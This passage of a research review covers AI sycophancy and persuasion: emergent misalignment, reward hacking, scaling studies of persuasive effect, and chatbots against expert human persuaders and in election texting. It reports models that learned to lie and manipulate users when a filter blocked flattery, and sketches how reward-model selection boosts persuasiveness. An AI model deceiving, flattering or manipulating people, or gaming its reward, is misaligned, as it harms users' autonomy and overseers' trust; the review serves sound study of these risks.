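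Later experiments have shown much larger spillovers, though mostly from other kinds of bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without this fine-tuning raised the rate to up to 45.4%.

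The effect of training a model on bad behaviour also depends on how that behaviour is presented. The same insecure code has much less effect when researchers present it as material for a security course. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly. Models became more broadly misaligned as they learned to hack, while models that never learned to hack did not. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed about as low as in the models that had never hacked.

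Sycophancy might spread in the same way if a model's training links it to deceit rather than politeness. Some evidence suggests that it differs from other ways of gaming a reward. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to behave more consistently suppressed reward hacking but amplified sycophancy. This is probably because sycophantic replies follow a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacks vary with the task. If both came from a single tendency to cheat, they should have risen or fallen together. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* also cites evidence that agreement and flattery correspond to separate patterns inside models, so even sycophancy may not be one trait.

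Misbehaviour also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that its extent varied between test questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reasons for the spread as still contested. The most direct evidence about training on approval comes from Williams and colleagues, whose models often carried harmful behaviour from one simulated setting into another. But these models had learned to lie and to encourage self-destructive acts, so the result does not show that a model with a milder fault, such as praising bad poems, would also carry harmful behaviour into new settings.

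### Early manipulation or a failure without strategy

On one reading of this evidence, sycophancy is an early stage of manipulation. Training on approval favours anything that raises approval, and flattery is the easiest method to find. A stronger optimiser would find others, as happened when the booking assistant learned to lie, and then to discourage people once lying no longer worked. If so, sycophancy today is a useful warning about more capable systems trained on the same kind of reward.

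The opposing view is that a sycophantic chatbot isn't trying to lead users to any particular belief. The chatbot simulated by Chandra and colleagues has no such goal. It supports whatever the user said last, and the same process that deludes some users makes others more confident of the truth. A system with its own aim would often have to disagree with users. To sell a bad investment to a sceptic, for example, it would have to change the sceptic's mind, and a chatbot's readiness to agree with sceptics isn't evidence of whether it could do that.

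Flattery could still be useful to such a system because it wins trust. A manipulator might agree with someone on other subjects for months before asking for money. People's liking for agreement would then still matter with a more capable system, even one that was not sycophantic in the usual sense. None of these experiments tested whether flattered people are easier to persuade about something else later, which would be simple to measure.

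The two views also differ on whether the strategy lies in the training process or in the finished model. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the new tactic emerged during training, after the filter blocked the old one. The finished model might have been following a habit without working out how to please anyone. Its written reasoning did sometimes discuss manipulating users, nearly always for their own supposed good, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers. A better test would block a finished model's usual tactic mid-conversation and see whether it tried another way to get the same result, since a model with only a habit of flattery should have no other tactic to switch to.

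Predicting how more capable models will behave depends heavily on whether a manipulative strategy is the model's own or a product of its training, though the difference may not matter to the people being manipulated. If the cause is a reward for approval, more capable models with that reward are likely to find more harmful ways to get it, and developers can reduce the danger by changing the reward. A system that acquired its aims in some other way could score close to zero on every test of sycophancy and still manipulate people very well, since it would not need to agree with anyone.

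## How persuasiveness changes with model scale and training

Training a chatbot on people's approval teaches it to agree with them, but persuading them requires changing what they think. Developers could make a model more persuasive by enlarging it or training it differently, and researchers have measured the effects of both. If persuasiveness grew steadily with some measurable quantity, forecasters could estimate how persuasive a model would be before anyone built it.

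### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages about 10 American political issues. They surveyed 25,982 American adults in the spring of 2024. Each adult gave an opinion on an issue after reading a message from one of the models, a message by a human researcher, or nothing. Each message was about 150 to 250 words.

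The persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of a model's number of weights. The figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), amount to

effect ≈ 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(number of weights / 37.9 billion)

A model with 37.9 billion weights, the average for the sample, moved readers by about 5.8 points. Doubling the number of weights adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2), whether the model grows from 1 billion to 2 billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion. Each additional point therefore requires a model about 2.2 times as large.

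Direct comparisons between models showed even less benefit from size. The formula predicts a 4.7-point gap between a model with 7 billion weights and one with 300 billion. But Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

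The smallest models were likely less persuasive in part because they often failed to write a usable message. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message out of 3 for whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on readers. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a statistically significant association with persuasion. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on this measure. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a correlation among 24 models does not prove the cause.

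In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers predicted an "imminent ceiling" on how persuasive larger models could make single messages, but in the published version they wrote only that more scaling "may not much increase" the messages' effect. The caution was justified, because they had not trained any model to persuade and readers could not reply to the messages.

### Conversations with 19 models

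Hackenburg and colleagues next studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, first comparing them with single messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points on British participants, and one from the much larger GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 points in a separate experiment. Conversations with the same models had effects 41% and 52% larger, respectively. Single messages had not become much more persuasive, but a forecast based only on their limits would have missed the gain from conversation.

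The researchers measured a model's scale by its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes. For open models, their figures equal

compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, do not publish such figures, so the researchers relied on outside estimates for their models.

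Across all the models, ten times the compute added an estimated 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The estimate was 1.83 among open models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way for ordinary conversation, and 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) among models with their developers' own post-training. The second interval is too wide to show that scale makes no difference to developers' models, but their estimated gain was significantly smaller than that of the uniformly trained ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which led the research, states in its Frontier AI Trends Report that persuasiveness increases with scale in both groups, but the estimate for developers' models is too uncertain to support that.

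Two versions of GPT-4o provide the best evidence that post-training can matter more than scale. The researchers treated the August 2024 and March 2025 versions as equal in scale, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison, a larger gain than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The later version also beat GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger. OpenAI keeps its training methods private, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible.

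| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute | 1.59 |
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
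| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the earlier GPT-4o. The reward model selected each reply from 12 drafts in one experiment and 20 in another. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading company's standard model, without that company's safeguards.

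The reward model helped the developers' models less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. If the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 100 about 2.5. Each extra draft therefore adds less, but doubling the variation between drafts doubles the gain. The drafts for a given conversation all followed the same persuasive strategy. They would vary more if the reward model could also choose between strategies, so the researchers regard their result as a lower bound.

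Of the eight instructions used to set the models' strategies, the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that psychologists and campaigners have recommended did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. These results reflect how well the models carried out the strategies, so a model better at listening might be more persuasive with deep canvassing.

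Personalisation added less than a point to persuasiveness with every method the researchers tried. They gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some trials also used nine facts, such as age and party, for training. The small effect may not carry over to a system with access to years of someone's messages, which would have far more information about them.

### Information density and accuracy

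Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% across developers' models.

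The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instruction, training and personalisation. They chose the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect in another, to avoid picking one that had merely been lucky. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and the number of claims rose from 5.6 to 22.5. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5.1 of the 6.5 points gained.

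By the same arithmetic, the 1.15 claims per conversation that the reward model added to the open models should have produced a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model may also have selected better claims or better ways of presenting them. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a reply's tone and length. Information density is therefore a plausible mechanism, but probably not the only one.

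Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. An automated check rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. Its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the earlier version's. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

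The false claims may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Although a smaller share of those claims were accurate, it still made roughly 15 or more accurate claims instead of 8 or fewer. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making so many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

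Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result also may not apply to arguments for false conclusions. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling a chatbot to be truthful made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

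If models make false claims mainly because they run out of facts, a more capable model with better access to evidence could be both more persuasive and more accurate. Fact-checking would then flag fewer of its conversations, although the model could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention.

### Extrapolating to 1,000 times the compute

Hackenburg and colleagues took 10.6 points as the effect of a leading model in 2025 and extended their trend to models with 10 and 100 times the compute. The formula is

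predicted effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute ÷ compute of a leading model in 2025)

The table extends the calculation to 1,000 times the compute and shows how much depends on which models set the slope.

| Compute | Slope from all models (1.59) | Slope from uniformly trained models (1.83) | Slope from developers' models (0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12.2 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| 100 times | 13.8 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
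| 1,000 times | 15.4 | 16.1 | 11.6 |

None of these predicted changes is dramatic. At the slope estimated from all models, doubling the 10.6-point effect would take more than 4 million times the compute. With 1,000 times the compute, the predicted effect is slightly below the 15.9 points that the researchers estimated for existing models with every improvement combined. Given the uncertainty in the slope, that prediction could be anywhere from about 13.8 to 17.0 points, but this range assumes that the straight-line trend continues.

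Measured persuasion cannot keep rising with model scale indefinitely, because the agreement scale stops at 100. Suppose half of the participants start at 40 and half at 90, and a persuader can move anyone by 20 points if there is room. The first half will rise by 20 and the second by 10, so the measured effect will be 15. A persuader twice as strong will move the first half by 40 and the second still by 10, so the measured effect will be 25, which is only two-thirds larger.

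People may also have limits unrelated to the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that suggest hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. They also doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations outside a paid survey.

Training methods could make a model more persuasive than its compute would predict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks. The group attributes this to new post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. A forecaster who considered only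 training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

Most of the models behind the trend line lacked such training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, driven by reasoning models, but persuasiveness may not have accelerated with them.

Compute is therefore a doubtful measure of capability, and the relationship may look different if researchers rank models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which general capability correlated strongly and positively with success at persuading people on nine controversial topics. Advanced reasoning models did significantly better. But models from different developers differ in many ways besides capability, so this correlation does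 not show that greater capability made them more persuasive.

The starting figure of 10.6 may also be too low. AISI acknowledges that its evaluations in general may underestimate a model's full ability. It often cannot fine-tune closed models, and it does not always build special software around them or give them as much computing time as would help. In its tests of hacking ability, better instructions and tools raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. A campaign with months to refine a persuasive chatbot might make similar gains.

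### A meta-analysis of earlier studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If persuasiveness grew quickly from one generation of models to the next, newer models should do better against human persuaders, but the type of model made no significant difference when tested alone.

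When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the topic and whether people could reply, they found the older GPT-3 family more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which was more persuasive than Claude 3. This odd ranking is probably unreliable. They estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns in the data. Every GPT-3 result also came from single messages and every Claude result from conversations, so the effects of model and format are hard to separate.

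The meta-analysis is a weak test of scaling. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, before the *Levers* results appeared. It also measures AI's advantage over human persuaders, whose quality varied across studies, rather than how much AI changes people's minds.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The issues were whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college tuition that state residents pay. They measured the change in the share of people taking the chatbot's side, so their figures can't be compared with average movements on a 100-point scale.

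In August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They raised opposition to the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for a video. A technical fault had stopped the minimum-wage video from playing, so the 5.9 figure is an adjusted result from an earlier experiment. The videos lasted at most a minute, while a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and could answer objections, so the format may explain much of the chatbots' advantage.

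Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They did not test old and new models side by side, but both of their experiments included xAI's Grok 4, so models can be compared across the two by measuring each against it. The table shows how much more, in percentage points, other models shifted people's views on the minimum wage than Grok 4 did.

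| Developer | Lead over Grok 4 in August 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |
| Google | 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |

All three developers' newer models had a larger lead, which is consistent with improved persuasiveness, but each increase could be due to chance. The experiments also differed. In August every chatbot argued against the higher wage, while in November each argued against whatever its participant believed.

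Grok 4's results are a reason to doubt that general capability determines persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues note that, according to xAI, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, about twice the score of OpenAI's slightly older o3. Yet it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. Grok 3 was likewise less persuasive than GPT-4o in the *Levers* study, despite having the highest estimated compute. A model's developer seems to affect its persuasiveness in ways that neither compute nor a general test captures.

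Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction to provide facts and evidence, word for word, and compared it with a simple instruction to persuade. On average, it no longer helped. In the November experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A safety team that tested GPT-5 only with the best instruction from the earlier study would have measured just over half the effect of the simple instruction.

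To see why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using more named sources and numbers was not significantly associated with changes of opinion. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, and arguing directly against them had the strongest negative one. The causation may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree.

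Telling a model to use more facts did not carry over as a technique, but this result does not refute information density as a mechanism. A rating for the use of sources differs from a count of claims, and newer models may supply plenty of facts without being told to. In 2026 contests between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues again traced AI's advantage to how quickly it supplied large amounts of information.

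### Separating the stages of training

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how much each step of post-training adds to a model's persuasiveness. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training it on pairs of arguments to favour the one that had changed more minds.

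The 835 American participants each read texts on 10 political questions. All the models' texts were personalised, while a control group read neutral ones. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion by 73% compared with training on conspiracy websites alone, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added another 0.03, which could be due to chance. With about 175 people in each of these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 standard deviations.

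This appears to be the opposite of the *Levers* result, where fine-tuning on persuasive conversations added almost nothing and a reward model helped. But the reward model in *Levers* chose between finished replies, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues changed the language model's weights. Their preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn in the last stage.

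The models also differed before fine-tuning. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may not be good at writing an orderly political argument. Fine-tuning on arguments could have taught it to do this competently, much as larger models in the single-message study gained persuasiveness by staying on topic. The open models in the *Levers* study could already hold a conversation, so fine-tuning had less room to improve them.

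On average, GPT-4's texts changed people's opinions no more than the neutral texts did, which is surprising because similar models were persuasive in many earlier experiments. The null result is uncertain, however, because a later analysis that adjusted for people's starting opinions estimated a positive effect for GPT-4. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their plan and tested only one small model. Their experiment supports the general claim that targeted training can make a model more persuasive, but it does not establish how training methods would rank on other models.

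### Findings that have lasted a generation

The claim that scale alone is a poor guide to persuasiveness has held up best. It was true of the two versions of GPT-4o, and Grok 4's weak results months later are consistent with it. This makes persuasiveness harder to forecast, because compute is easier to predict than what a developer will do in post-training. Persuasiveness could also jump between two releases of the same size, without the construction of a new data centre that forecasters could notice beforehand.

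The estimate of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute has not been properly tested on later models. To test it, researchers would need to fine-tune a newer family of open models uniformly and repeat the same conversations. For closed models, including an unchanged older model in every round would show whether newer models were more persuasive or participants were easier to persuade.

Within months, the instruction to use facts was no longer the best choice for GPT models. The finding that personalisation adds little is still untested on the newer models, because Chen and colleagues did not vary personalisation and Dalmiere and colleagues personalised every model's texts. Neither study measured whether more persuasive models were still less accurate. A safety team therefore has good reason to try several instructions on each new model and recheck the accuracy of its claims, rather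 than rely on its predecessor's results.

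## AI against expert human persuaders, in experiments and in the world

Comparing models with one another shows which is most persuasive, but not whether any is more persuasive than the campaigners and fundraisers people already deal with. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing chatbots with 295 human persuaders. The chatbots were more persuasive than every group of humans, except when the researchers limited them to writing at human speed and length. Several writers have since asked why so little of this ability shows in elections and online influence campaigns.

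### Chatbots against four groups of people

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The chatbots ran on leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed the chatbots to supply facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* study.

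Ordinary people from a survey site provided a baseline. The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change minds, and invited roughly the top tenth back. The elite debaters voted on which proposals to use, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

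| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | Chatbots' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The chatbots' effect was about 12.9 points. The debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 below the chatbots' average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

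Prizes of up to £1,000 gave the winners, debaters and canvassers good reason to try. But the chat software slowed them down by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, and the canvassers had presumably done most of their work by talking. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might anyone the listener already knows and trusts. The experiments therefore compare AI only with skilled strangers who are typing, a much narrower group than human persuaders in general.

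### Coaching the debaters and slowing the chatbots

The chatbots' lead might be temporary if people could learn their methods. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

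Afterwards the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The chatbots still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the length and speed of the chatbots' messages worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added a constrained version that sent about 55 words after about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters was zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

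The limit cut a chatbot's output from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, compared with about 280 for a coached debater. These totals are words per message multiplied by the average number of exchanges. The limit also cut the chatbots' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the constrained chatbots' arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned correspondingly less. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

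These results suggest that information density is the main source of the chatbots' advantage, though the constraint changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation. That was an increase of 1.6, which implies a total of about 4.6, yet they were as persuasive as a constrained chatbot that made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they did something else useful that the count does not capture.

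True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05), so their own judgement was a poor defence against false claims.

### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a chat of about ten minutes. It compared 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to describe concretely what individual donations achieve.

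Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch objects that the result may not generalise to real decisions about giving, since only fractions of a pound were at stake. The money was also a bonus that participants had just received, and persuading someone to give away 20 pence of it is very different from persuading them to set up a monthly payment.

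### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people from the donation experiment did with a new £1 bonus.

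About a seventh of the chatbots' effect remained, compared with more than a third after one month in the *Levers* study. The models and methods differed, so the two figures are not points on a single decay curve, but they suggest that opinions keep drifting back long after the first few weeks.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect real persuasion, because people who had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for months. The fading may matter less if the conversations are repeated. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week might have the effect renewed each time, or might stop listening. The experiments do not show which, because they followed up on conversations without repeating them in a controlled way.

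### A familiar mechanism, delivered faster

These contests are good evidence for part of the continuity argument. The chatbots beat the experts at giving reasons and evidence, which debaters have always done. Humans who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, so people seem to respond to information in much the same way whoever supplies it. A researcher who had studied human debaters, and knew only that machines would write far more and far faster, could have predicted that the machines would win, but not by how much.

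The evidence is weaker for the premise that a more capable system will rely mainly on a known mechanism. The chatbots supplied information because the researchers told them to, and they might have used a different method without that instruction.

Writing faster would also give later models no further advantage, because people could not read any faster. The chatbots already reply in under a second, and their 1,900 words take about eight minutes to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. That is more than half of a median conversation. Further gains would have to come from better choices of facts and arguments, longer contact, or a mechanism that these experiments did not test.

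Researchers could use the constrained chatbot to detect such a change. At equal speed and length, the 2026 models were no better than coached debaters. If a later model beat the debaters under the same limits, volume could not be the reason, and findings about information density would no longer explain its success. Researchers would need to try several strategies, though, because the constrained chatbots were still following the instruction to provide information, which suits long messages. A different strategy might have won even with 55 words at a time.

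### Getting people to reply

The continuity argument also requires the setting that researchers studied to resemble the one that matters. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it usually does not, because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He describes an experiment in which conversations with AI during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements do. But the researchers had arranged for the participants to talk with the AI, so it did not have to get their attention first.

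Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs a campaign between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating text costs very little, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money goes on reaching voters.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and answers "no" to whether persuasion in studies translates into persuasion in the world. Tadepalli cites CBS News as reporting that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections got replies to its chatbot from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

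A simple formula shows what this does to a large effect:

average effect on everyone targeted = share who reply × effect on those who reply

If 1.7% of the people contacted reply and the effect on them is 12.9 points, the average effect across everyone contacted is 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. If the effect on those who replied fades to 1.9 points after some months, the average falls to about 0.03. Even a persuader that moved everyone who replied by 50 points would shift the average by only 0.85 points.

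This calculation favors the chatbot by assuming that people who answer a campaign's text are as easy to persuade as paid participants who finish a conversation. Some of the replies are presumably requests to stop. But the calculation also leaves out any influence on people who read the text without answering, or who hear about it from others.

Doubling the reply rate would help the campaign as much as doubling the effect of each conversation. Laboratory experiments measure only the effect of each conversation, because the researchers have already paid for the participants' attention. They therefore don't show whether a more capable system would also be better at getting strangers to reply.

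### The election evidence at its sources

Other reports broadly confirm that few people reply. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a chatbot that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group behind it said it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a feature in *Science* reporting that 73 out of 8,000 people, also about 0.9%, were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

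NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports a higher estimate from Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns. He said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At that response rate, the average effect in the formula would be 0.6 to 1.3 points, which could decide a close race. But Santalucia also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. The figures are consistent if some people received several texts, or if the firm counts only longer exchanges as conversations. As a vendor, the firm also has an interest in reporting the higher rate.

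These rates are weak evidence of how persuasive the chatbots were. NPR reports that a human almost always writes the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. The rates therefore mostly measure how people treat unsolicited campaign messages, which many people dislike. A woman in Cleveland who sometimes received five a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed".

Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if these ads had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but reports that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

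An AI-made advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, and in earlier experiments AI-written messages were about as persuasive as human-written ones, so those results gave no reason to expect a late Republican surge. Polls are also much too imprecise to detect effects as small as those measured in the laboratory. A polling error of four points is nearly twenty times the average effect in the worked example, so a chatbot could have had exactly the effect that the laboratory results imply without it being detectable in the polls.

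The Wisconsin result is no more informative, because Taylor won by such a wide margin that the chatbot is very unlikely to have decided the race.

Tadepalli also gives two reasons why experiments make persuasion look easy, and the contests with experts provide evidence about both. One is that study volunteers probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly. This may be true of many participants, but the chatbots converted nearly half of those who began as opponents, and their lead was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less). The other is that participants trust AI by default. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants that they were talking to an AI, although the instant 300-word replies must have made many of them suspect it.

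### Influence operations

Foreign governments have strong motives to use persuasive AI and few scruples about it, so their results might be a better test of it than those of cautious election campaigns. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, which Tadepalli cites, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. Across OpenAI's reports, many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

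This is a clear record of failure, but it dates from 2024, before the models that beat the debaters existed. The operations mostly published posts for people to read, which is not what the experiments tested. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer reports that covert operations have begun to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, but those reports are not evidence that the conversations succeed.

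Tadepalli's newest example is several hundred fake accounts used to argue for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. This impression may well be right, but nobody appears to have surveyed the people who read the posts.

### Slow adoption and poor detection

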